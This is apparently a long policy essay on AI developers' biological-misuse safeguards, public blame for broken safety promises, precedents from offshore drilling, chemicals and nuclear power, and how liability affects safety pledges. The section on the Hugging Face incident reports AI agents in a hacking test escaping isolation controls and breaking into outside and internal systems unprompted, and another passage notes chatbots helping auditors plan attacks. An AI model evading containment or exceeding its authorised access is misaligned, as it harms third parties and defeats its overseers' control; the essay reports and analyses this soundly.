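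If an attacker defeated a working filter, the company would have a stronger defence, because it did what it said it would do. The findings on omission, honest hypocrites and inoculation all suggest that the public would react more mildly, especially if the company had warned that this could happen. But few people would have read the warnings, and press summaries often drop them, as some did with Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report. A person who remembers only that the company had "bioweapon safeguards" would probably see a broken promise.

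An incident involving a model that the promised safeguards don't cover falls between a broken promise and no promise. Anthropic never claimed that ASL-3 covered Claude Haiku 4.5, but someone who had heard that Anthropic protects its models against biological misuse might feel misled if they learned that an attacker had used Haiku.

The hypocrisy research has little bearing on a developer that honestly misjudged a model's abilities, because that developer would have broken no promise. Other research suggests that its risk assessment could still count against it. The legal economist Kip Viscusi reported in 2000 that people acting as jurors gave harsher punishments to companies that had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save than to companies that had accepted a risk without a formal analysis.

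Viscusi's finding is also relevant when a company loosens a filter, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. If someone took advantage of the change to prepare an attack, many people would think the company had traded safety for convenience, even if the decision was reasonable when Anthropic made it. Negligence law requires developers to weigh such tradeoffs, so a document recording that analysis could support a developer's legal defense but also turn a jury against it.

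After a theft of model weights, the developer would be the victim of a crime, and nobody has run a comparable experiment. If one developer had refused to help the attacker and another had helped, the refusal would give the first company a strong public defence. If the second company had promised nothing, it would avoid the charge of hypocrisy but not the blame for the harm. In the study of honest hypocrites, participants still judged the silent wrongdoers for what they had done.

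People may also pay little attention to the effects of punishment. Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov (1993) asked participants, including a group of judges, to set penalties for harm from vaccines and birth control pills. Most set the same penalty whether they were told it would lead the company to make a safer product or to stop selling the product, leaving less safe ones on the market. A developer that warned of the side effects of a heavy penalty might therefore persuade few people.

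### How much do people trust AI companies already?

A broken promise can destroy trust only if people had some to begin with. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 US adults, conducted in August 2024 and published in April 2025, about six in ten had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Distrust of regulators was slightly more common, with 62% having little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively.

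Most Americans still want rules for AI. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit that works on technology and national security, surveyed 3,128 US adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025. When asked to choose, 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred developing AI quickly even if that meant fewer rules. About seven in ten supported safety tests by independent experts.

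British opinion is similar. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024 and published the results in March 2025. About three-quarters thought it important that government or regulators, not just private companies, oversee AI safety. Nearly nine in ten thought it important that the authorities be able to stop the use of AI products that pose a risk of serious harm.

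Most US adults also supported a stricter position. In a Future of Life Institute survey of 2,000 US adults in autumn 2025, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. The institute campaigns for such a policy, and the question was about a hypothetical technology, so the figure is weaker evidence of support for testing today's models.

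All four surveys predate Anthropic's September 2026 report, and none covered biological safeguards or punishing a company that broke a promise. They suggest that many people would see an incident as confirming what they already believed. That could limit the betrayal effect, because people who never trusted the company would feel less betrayed. The effect would probably be larger among the minority who did trust it, including businesses that had chosen a supplier for its safety record.

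### How a survey could test this directly

A survey experiment could give each participant one version of a short news story about the same attack, with only a few details changed. The most important detail is what the company had said beforehand, which could be nothing, a vague assurance, a specific claim that a filter screens every conversation, or that claim with a warning that some attackers may get through. The story would also have to vary whether the filter was off or was running and the attacker got past it. Comparing two companies that ran no filter, one that had promised a filter and one that had promised nothing, would isolate the effect of the promise, because their conduct would otherwise be identical.

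These variations make eight stories. With 2,400 participants, 600 people would read each statement, enough to detect a difference in blame of about 0.16 standard deviations between two statements at the usual 80% power. A promise might add more blame when the filter was off than when it was beaten, but the same survey could reliably detect that difference only if it was at least about 0.32 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take roughly 6,300 participants.

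Researchers would also need to vary the number of deaths, the company's reputation, and whether the company or a journalist revealed the failure. Some participants should see the company's warning in full and others only a headline, since most people would see only the headline. The survey should ask separately about blame, damages, willingness to keep using the product, and support for mandatory testing, because customers could forgive a company and still want the law to stop it from setting its own rules.

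## Do incidents turn voluntary safety programmes into law?

After a biological attack, lawmakers might try to make AI companies' voluntary safeguards compulsory. Governments faced a similar choice after disasters in offshore drilling, chemicals and nuclear power. Companies in all three industries ran their own safety programmes, but the government quickly turned the industry's programme into law only in drilling.

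### Offshore drilling

In 1993 the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's trade association, published Recommended Practice 75 (RP 75), a voluntary guide to managing safety on offshore platforms. It covers tasks such as analysing hazards, training workers, maintaining equipment and investigating accidents. The federal drilling regulator, BOEMRE, states in *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2010) that companies producing 98% of the oil and gas in federal waters reported having such a programme in 1998. By 2006 the figure had fallen to about 60%.

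In May 2006 the regulator announced that it was considering making these programmes compulsory. In June 2009 it proposed to require four parts of RP 75, covering hazard analysis, operating procedures, the condition of equipment, and control of changes. Most people who commented wanted the programme to stay voluntary. They called the industry's safety record excellent, and some pointed out that in 2003 the regulator itself had thought the voluntary approach was working well.

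On 15 October 2010, less than six months after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, BOEMRE published a rule requiring operators to follow all of RP 75. According to Offshore's *API, BSEE release new standards, rules*, they had until November 2011 to put a programme in place.

The rulemaking began before the explosion. The explosion's cause was still under investigation, so BOEMRE relied mainly on ten years of earlier incidents, most of which it traced to human factors and not to equipment failure. BOEMRE said it had extended the rule to all of RP 75 because some commenters had asked for that, and because a 1996 law required agencies to use private standards where possible. The explosion probably mattered too, since it made the argument about an excellent safety record much harder to defend. Without it, BOEMRE might have finished a narrower rule.

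BOEMRE expected the rule to impose no set-up costs on the companies that drilled most, because all of them already had a programme. It estimated that a moderately active operator without one would spend $365,000.

BOEMRE could fine companies that broke the rule or bar them from operating, but it let them use their own qualified staff as auditors. A later revision, published in 2013 and described in BSEE's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS) Fact Sheet*, made independent audits compulsory.

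### Chemicals

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The US chemical industry launched its voluntary safety programme, Responsible Care, in October 1989. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so an accident at one hurt the others too.

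The industry's trade association required all its members to adopt Responsible Care, whose six codes contained more than 100 management practices. The codes specified practices but not the results companies had to achieve. One called for continuing cuts in waste, which a company could satisfy by redesigning a factory or by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

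King and Lenox tested whether Responsible Care reduced pollution. They used reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and compared each plant's emissions with the level they would expect for its size and line of business. Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members, and King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members. They measured routine emissions because accidents are too rare to compare, so the study can't show whether the programme made another Bhopal less likely.

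King and Lenox argue that a company can join a programme without penalties, do very little and still look like its more careful competitors. After an accident, the company can use its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent.

The researchers could test Responsible Care only because Congress passed a law in 1986, less than two years after Bhopal, requiring companies to report their releases of toxic chemicals. The law left companies free to run their plants as they chose, but the government published the reports, so outsiders could compare companies' releases.

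The industry later made its programme stricter. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responding to the research said that companies had replaced the old codes and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King concludes that these programmes work better when campaigners or the threat of regulation put pressure on members and someone impartial checks compliance.

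Federal rules on security at chemical plants came in 2007, more than 22 years after Bhopal. They were a response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, after which officials feared that terrorists would attack a plant or steal chemicals from one. In 2006, Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security power to set standards, but let that power expire in July 2023.

### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Nine months later, the companies that ran US nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. INPO grades each plant and shares the results privately with the industry's chief executives. The plants' mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums.

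Unlike Responsible Care, INPO had an existing federal regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can shut them down. After the accident the NRC imposed new requirements on equipment, staffing and emergency planning, while INPO pressed plants to exceed the legal minimum, and the two have worked alongside each other since. King and Lenox note that INPO twice gave its assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

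INPO's success also delayed a binding rule. In a 1982 statute, Congress told the NRC to set training requirements for plant staff. The NRC responded in 1985 with a policy statement that left training to the industry's own accreditation system. In *Public Citizen v. NRC* (1990), a federal appeals court held that Congress had ordered binding requirements, and the NRC issued a rule in 1993.

| Industry | Voluntary programme | Incident | What became binding | Time after the incident |
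| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offshore drilling | RP 75, 1993 | Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | All of RP 75 | Under 6 months, after 4 years of preparation |
| Chemicals | Responsible Care, 1989 | Bhopal, 1984 | Reports of toxic releases, then site security | Under 2 years for reports, 22 years for security |
| Nuclear power | INPO, 1979 | Three Mile Island, 1979 | New safety requirements, then a training rule | About 1 year for the first requirements, 14 years for training |

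### What made a law possible

RP 75 became law quickly partly because BOEMRE could adopt the whole text. The agency incorporated the guide into its regulations by reference, then added some clarifications and rules on records and audits. Congress would have gained little by doing the same with Responsible Care, because its duty to cut waste didn't specify an amount, so a company could hardly breach it.

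Legal authority mattered at least as much. BOEMRE already had power over safety in federal waters, as the NRC did over reactors, so neither had to wait for a new statute. No federal agency had general power over security at chemical plants until Congress created that power.

A regulator also needs proof that voluntary compliance is falling short. BOEMRE could show that only 54% of offshore operators had a safety programme in 2009, and that some of those programmes left out parts of RP 75. It dismissed companies' voluntarily submitted data as incomplete and unverified.

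Companies may also want the law to bind their competitors, especially when one firm's accident damages the whole industry. But most commenters opposed the drilling rule, even though the largest operators already had programmes. The rule passed anyway. Nuclear companies had more to lose from each other's accidents than almost anyone, and responded by creating INPO, a private body. A shared interest in safety can therefore produce a stronger voluntary programme without producing a law. Three American industries are too few to establish a general rule, but they give some idea of what to look for in AI.

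### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

The AI incident that has come closest to the role of Deepwater Horizon did not involve biology. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Nobody had told the agents to target Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing how well they could hack, and had reduced their safeguards for the test. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the agents got around controls meant to isolate them and also broke into parts of the company's own research systems.

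Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

### What Washington did

Senator Hawley opened his investigation of OpenAI in September, and by early December Congress had still passed no binding law on frontier AI safety. November's elections may change that. According to Wiblin's podcast episode *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, which argues for strong AI laws, Democrats won at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which would require 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans.

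Wiblin considers a veto the main obstacle, because President Trump opposes binding AI regulation. He suggests starting with measures that both parties may support, such as whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reports to Congress, or attaching provisions to bills that Congress has to pass. Congress used a spending bill this way in 2006 to create the chemical-security power.

MeriTalk reports that Senator Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee, plans an early hearing on the dangers of AI and wants legislation. Her main evidence is a Government Accountability Office audit in which four chatbots helped auditors plan attacks. The office judged the resulting plans largely viable.

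On 9 September, the day before Hawley opened his investigation, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. In its later proposals, it asks governments to require developers, and the companies that host or use their models, to secure the systems they control. It also wants public institutions to evaluate models before release. OpenAI has an interest in looking cooperative and in rules that also bind its competitors, but lawmakers can still cite its support against the objection that regulation would be unworkable.

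The White House chose a voluntary accord, which Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXSI) signed on 29 September. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the companies will use internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that officials were considering giving the accord legal force.

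By December the accord was still voluntary but had deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies also committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" for a board committee to review compliance by then. The plans for these controls must cover biological security as well as cybersecurity, according to *EUA* (2026), a report in the Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco. The companies will coordinate the work through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry association.

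### What California did

On 18 September Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which gave officials until 16 November to recommend stronger AI safety laws. He had vetoed a tougher bill two years earlier (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The order mentions AI agents that had hacked other companies and "apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons". The quoted phrase probably refers to Anthropic's five cases, and it is a stronger claim than Anthropic made.

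Newsom asked officials to consider placing independent auditors inside AI laboratories, having independent bodies verify safety frameworks, requiring a "kill switch", and widening the definition of reportable incidents. The wider definition concerned loss of control over a model, so it would cover another attack like the one on Hugging Face but not a foiled biological plot by an ordinary user. Existing state laws probably don't require such a plot to be reported either. Lawmakers often respond to the kind of incident that has just happened, as Congress did when it regulated security at chemical plants after a terrorist attack.

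The recommendations went further than the order. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards for all developers, and independent bodies would check models during training, development and deployment. Officials could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that companies would have 48 hours to report a critical incident, instead of the current 15 days. State officials might also assign auditors to developers instead of letting them choose their own.

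None of this is binding yet. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* (2026) reports that the legislature would have to approve the proposal, and that California currently has no power to shut down a model in this way. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly from January. In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), Becerra says companies "do not get to grade their own safety".

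California had been working on independent checks before July, so the Hugging Face incident sped up and widened an existing effort, as the Deepwater Horizon explosion did for drilling. Unlike BOEMRE, which could issue its rule itself, Newsom's officials could only advise.

### How close is AI to a binding rule?

Lawmakers could copy from the safety frameworks developers have published and from the EU's detailed code of practice. An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have federal agencies sort models into hazard levels and set the safeguards each level requires, much as the government does for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on those laboratory rules, so a national scale could closely resemble a company's voluntary one.

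The existing texts may be too loose to copy directly. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that even under the EU's binding law, developers have considerable freedom in how they evaluate biological risk. They use different methods and baselines, which makes their results hard to compare. Programmes that give approved users freer access get less consistent attention, although the most capable biology models are now released through them. A US law that only required companies to follow such evaluations would have the same weakness as Responsible Care's code on waste.

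Proof is harder to get in biology than it was in the Hugging Face case, where the victim was a technology company that noticed the break-in and announced it. After a biological attack, investigators would depend heavily on the developer to learn whether its filter had been on. Even METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). CalMatters reports that a METR employee told California senators that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, though the credits don't show that METR went easy on OpenAI.

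The United States also lacks a federal regulator with power to set safety rules for AI models, which is the biggest difference from drilling. If an attack happened in 2027, no federal agency could make a voluntary standard compulsory in six months. Congress would first have to pass a law, possibly over a veto. The states could probably move sooner, because California, New York and Illinois can already enforce developers' own frameworks, and New York's new office can make rules.

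Some leading developers want binding rules. Like nuclear companies, they could all suffer if one of them caused a disaster, and Anthropic has told investors this. But every US nuclear plant needs a federal licence, while anyone in the world can release a model for others to download. A law that covered Anthropic and OpenAI might not cover the models they worry about most.

### The case for one national law

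Some politicians and companies want federal pre-emption, a national law that would override state AI laws. The argument is fairly strong for biological weapons. A developer usually releases the same model across the country, and an outbreak would not stop at a state border. Federal agencies also have classified knowledge about weapons that state officials don't. Under separate state laws, a company dealing with an attack might have to report it to several states with different deadlines, using staff it needs for the response. A strict state can also end up setting policy for people who have no vote there.

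The Trump administration has pushed to limit state regulation of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Newsom Signs Executive Order to Strengthen AI Safeguards, Clashing with Federal Policy* (2026) describes a December 2025 White House order that told officials to identify "onerous" state AI laws, and repeated proposals for a ten-year moratorium on state regulation. The Senate rejected a version of the moratorium 99 to 1 in July 2025, and Dario Amodei publicly opposed the idea. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the administration needs Congress or the courts to do so.

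The main objection to pre-emption is that if Congress blocked the state laws and relied on the White House accord, a developer that left its biology filter off would no longer face a state penalty for departing from its framework. Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) notes that no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents. Pre-emption is much easier to defend if the national law is at least as demanding as the state laws it replaces.

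Congress could also pre-empt only some state law. Federal law controls radiation safety at nuclear plants, for example, but in *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984) the Supreme Court still let the estate of a contaminated worker seek damages under state law. A national AI law could similarly set one standard for biological safeguards while leaving victims free to sue for negligence. A broad pre-emption clause, however, could remove their claims along with the state's reporting rules.

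### Do declared safeguards help or hinder a law?

Legislators could copy declared biological safeguards into law. The easiest to copy are specific and checkable, such as running a classifier on every conversation or verifying users before giving them advanced help with biology. Developers that already run these protections couldn't easily argue that they are impossible or too expensive. A promise to release a model only when the company is "confident" would be much harder to turn into a rule. The minimum standards that the accord's signatories have promised for January 2027 may be more useful to legislators than one company's safeguards, because six companies will have agreed to them.

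The same safeguards could persuade lawmakers that they don't need to act. The drilling regulator was content with a voluntary programme in 2003, while participation was falling, and the NRC relied on INPO's training system for years after Congress asked for rules. Opponents of regulation can already say that the big AI companies have classifiers, outside auditors and an agreement with the president. They can add that a statute would lock in today's methods, which is a real concern when developers change their filters every few months. Their case is weaker if nobody independent has tested the filters.

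An incident could strengthen or weaken the case for making voluntary safeguards compulsory, depending on how the attacker got help. If the model's developer had no classifier but its competitors did, lawmakers would have a good reason to require classifiers, much as BOEMRE argued when it found that many drilling companies had no safety programme. If a company had promised a classifier and left it off, the obvious remedy would be independent inspection. If the attacker got past a classifier that was running, requiring classifiers by law would only oblige everyone to use a defence that had just failed, so lawmakers would probably turn to something else, such as checking users' identities. If the attacker ran a downloaded model on his own computer, a rule requiring developers to screen every conversation would not have affected him.

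## Does holding developers to their promises discourage promising?

The specific promises that legislators can most easily copy are also easy for a company to break. Breaking one could lead to a deception case, a shareholder suit or a penalty under California law, while a vague assurance carries almost no such risk. A company's lawyers might therefore advise it to publish less, or to replace exact claims with phrases like "appropriate safeguards". If enough developers took that advice, victims and regulators would lose much of the evidence they need.

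The worry applies mainly to laws about statements, since silence would not protect a developer in a negligence suit.

### How the pledges changed

A company may prefer looser rules even when it doesn't fear a lawsuit. Anthropic found its detailed rules hard to keep before any law enforced them. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) lists where it fell short during the first year of its Responsible Scaling Policy. For example, one round of tests finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls posed minimal risk and concluded that "we needed to incorporate more flexibility into our policies". The October 2024 version doubled the interval between tests to six months and replaced lists of required safeguards with broader standards. Anthropic's reasons were partly technical, since the short interval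 had led to rushed tests.

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the range of thieves that the security standard had to stop. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded every employee who has access to the systems that process model weights, or can request it, whether or not a state has compromised them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the threats in question "do not warrant protection against either group". The company argued that large numbers of people were more likely to get an unguarded model through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and that few employees could steal one.

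That reasoning is plausible for novices seeking weapons help. It is less convincing for organised criminals, whom the standard still covers, because they could bribe or hack an employee with access. Anthropic called the change a "minor revision", but outsiders can't judge that without knowing how many employees have such access. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in Obsolete that month, was more critical of the company. The timing suggests Anthropic might have struggled to meet the older standard by the release date, though no public evidence establishes this.

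A month earlier, OpenAI said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It explained in the framework that such a release could "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". In other words, strict protection at OpenAI prevents less harm if other companies already offer dangerous help.

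To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also stay more protective than the competitor, to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. The conditions address part of that criticism, but OpenAI also lets its safety advisers consider the risk from competitors' models when they decide whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, and the framework doesn't require a public announcement each time.

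Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a promise from the May 2025 version of its policy. It had promised that if it could not provide the security a model required, it would pause the training of equally capable models until it could. Anthropic kept a duty to delay only for models that could double the pace of AI progress, and only if it either is clearly ahead of its competitors or has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can show that they have contained the risk. Neither condition depends on a model's biological abilities.

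Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gives three reasons for the rewrite. First, tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for example, Anthropic's models passed most quick tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. The second reason was "an anti-regulatory political climate", and the third was that the stricter safeguards planned for later models were "very hard to meet unilaterally". In the policy itself, Anthropic described a collective action problem in which, if careful companies paused, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace".

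### Was it liability or competition?

Neither company gave liability as a reason. That is weak evidence, because a company would be unlikely to say it was weakening a safety policy to avoid lawsuits. The parts they removed are better evidence. A company afraid of lawsuits would cut precise descriptions of its current safeguards, since logs can prove them false. Anthropic kept a fairly precise biological commitment in its 2026 policy, promising classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. It dropped its commitment to pause, which could have hurt it far more in a race with competitors.

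The dates also point to competition. OpenAI's clause and the narrower ASL-3 standard came months before California passed SB 53. The February 2026 rewrite is harder to interpret, because SB 53 had begun to penalise departures from published frameworks only weeks earlier. Even so, its maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small compared with the cost of stopping work on a leading model. Constantin (2026) also reports, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI's new monitoring uses about 20% more computing, so a competitor that skipped such monitoring could offer the same service more cheaply.

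Legal risk has had a clearer effect on which documents companies put their promises in. Anthropic wrote in its 2026 policy that it would meet legal requirements "through separate documents" where they differed from the policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is designed to meet "baseline legal requirements", and the company's legal department oversees changes to it. It commits OpenAI to "appropriate safety mitigations" and says the company may seek advice from outside experts. OpenAI lists classifiers among the tools that help it decide whether it needs more protection, but does not promise to run one on every conversation. The company says its *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation for its practices, including those that go beyond the law.

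This is close to what the worry predicts, since the document written for regulators promises less than the voluntary ones. But Anthropic's rewrite also required a public risk report every three to six months, which must describe noteworthy departures from the safeguards in the previous report. Anthropic disclosed the 133 million unfiltered contractor exchanges in one of these reports. Although it now promises less about what it will do, it publishes more about what it has done, which may be more useful to someone investigating an incident.

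### What happened to climate pledges

Climate pledges have faced legal challenges for longer than AI developers' promises have. Many companies announced targets for cutting emissions, and regulators and campaigners then began suing some of them over misleading claims. Some companies now say less about their environmental work than they could, a practice called greenhushing.

The best-known figures come from South Pole, which sells climate consulting and carbon credits. In 2022 it surveyed more than 1,200 companies in 12 countries and found that 23% did not plan to publicise their science-based emissions targets beyond the minimum. In a later survey of about 1,400 companies, 58% said they were reducing their climate communications. Both surveys rely on self-reporting and can't separate the effect of legal risk from that of fear of bad publicity or political attack.

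Xavier Font, Islam Elgammal and Ian Lamond (2017) compared the websites of 31 small tourism businesses in England's Peak District with audits of what the businesses did. The websites mentioned only 30% of the businesses' sustainability practices. The owners were mainly trying not to make holidaymakers feel guilty, so the study shows that honest firms may stay quiet about their good practices, but not that lawsuits make them do so.

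Canada is a closer test of legal risk. In June 2024 it began requiring companies to have proper evidence for claims about the environmental benefits of their business. The Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands producers, responded by removing almost everything from its website. In 2025 Royal Bank of Canada dropped a target of C$500 billion in sustainable finance, partly citing the new law. That autumn the government proposed to repeal parts of the law. The timing makes the law a likely cause in both cases, but two prominent examples aren't enough to tell how common the response was. Some of the lost material may also have been misleading, in which case the public gained from its removal.

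The total number of net-zero pledges kept growing while legal risk rose. Net Zero Tracker, a research project that follows the 2,000 largest listed companies, counted 702 with net-zero targets in June 2022 and 1,003 in October 2023. Companies may therefore keep promising net zero while publishing less of the detail that could prove them wrong. AI developers might do the same, announcing that they protect against biological misuse without saying which models their classifiers cover.

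Evidence from shareholder suits is stronger because researchers could follow the same firms over time. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk (2009) studied companies in 827 disclosure-related class actions filed in the US between 1996 and 2005, and found that the companies gave investors less information after being sued. Companies that have not been sued may react less strongly, though.

Thomas Lyon and John Maxwell (2011) show in a mathematical model why punishment can have this effect. A company with some good news and some bad would like to publish only the good. If campaigners punish selective accounts, the company can avoid punishment by publishing everything or nothing. Under some conditions it does better to publish nothing, because campaigners punish only companies that have published something.

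### Can the law make silence less attractive?

A duty to publish, such as the one in SB 53, removes the option of saying nothing. The market could in theory do the same, but only if customers cared about biological safeguards and could check what developers said about them. Most don't care or can't check, which is a good argument for a legal duty. If customers did both, and assumed that a silent developer had average safeguards, every developer with better ones would gain by publishing. The average among the silent developers would then fall, and the best of them would have a reason to publish too, until only the worst stayed silent.

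Companies can meet the duty with vague documents, as OpenAI's governance framework partly shows, so lawmakers could instead require particular facts, such as which models a classifier covers and how many hours it was off in the past quarter. Companies could fairly refuse to publish how a filter works, but a report of past outages reveals little once the company has fixed them. A list of uncovered models is more sensitive, so a company could give it to a regulator in confidence.

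Another reply is to reward developers for keeping their commitments. A safe harbour could protect a developer from some liability if an independent auditor confirmed that it had done so. California's SB 813 stops short of this, making an audit relevant to a lawsuit but not decisive. Some evidence suggests that legal protection encourages companies to speak. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson (2001) studied about 500 US technology and pharmaceutical companies before and after Congress created the 1995 safe harbour for financial forecasts. More companies issued forecasts afterwards, and the increase was larger among those most at risk of being sued.

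The main objection to a safe harbour is that it may protect weak pledges. Suppose one developer promises to screen every biology conversation and its filter fails for a week. Another promises only to review a sample of conversations each month, and does so. If the safe harbour covers developers who keep their own promises, it protects the second developer and not the first, although the first did far more to prevent an attack. Victims suing the second developer for negligence would also lose their best argument, that its competitors took more care. Developers would then have a strong reason to promise little.

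Lawmakers could reduce this problem by tying protection to an outside standard. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence against certain data-breach claims if their security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A company can't earn the defence by following weak rules it wrote itself. But Ohio could borrow established cybersecurity standards, while developers still measure biological risk in different ways. A safe harbour created now would probably rest on standards that developers had largely written. A more cautious version would spare audited companies from fines or punitive damages but leave victims free to claim compensation.

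Courts and regulators could also treat a departure that a company explains in advance differently from one it hides. Deception law already does this to some extent, because a developer that announces a weaker filter has corrected its earlier claim. Under a policy dating from 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of a fine for companies that find a violation through their own audits, report it promptly and correct it, unless the violation caused serious harm. Michael Toffel and Jodi Short (2011) found that companies that reported their own violations and committed to self-policing later improved their compliance. A similar rule for AI could encourage developers to report a lapse, such as a classifier that had been off, before anyone exploits it, without excusing them after an attack.

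A company could lower its standards just before it would have broken them. Anthropic publicly changed a standard in May 2025, eight days before that standard first applied. Under SB 53's 30-day rule, a developer could weaken a safeguard, release a model and explain the change afterwards.

A notice period would help if it applied only to changes that reduce protection, so that it didn't delay stronger filters. But companies and regulators would disagree about which changes those are. If this rule had applied when Anthropic changed Fable 5's biology filter to reduce false alarms, a regulator would have had to decide whether the new filter was weaker or only more accurate, probably using Anthropic's own tests.
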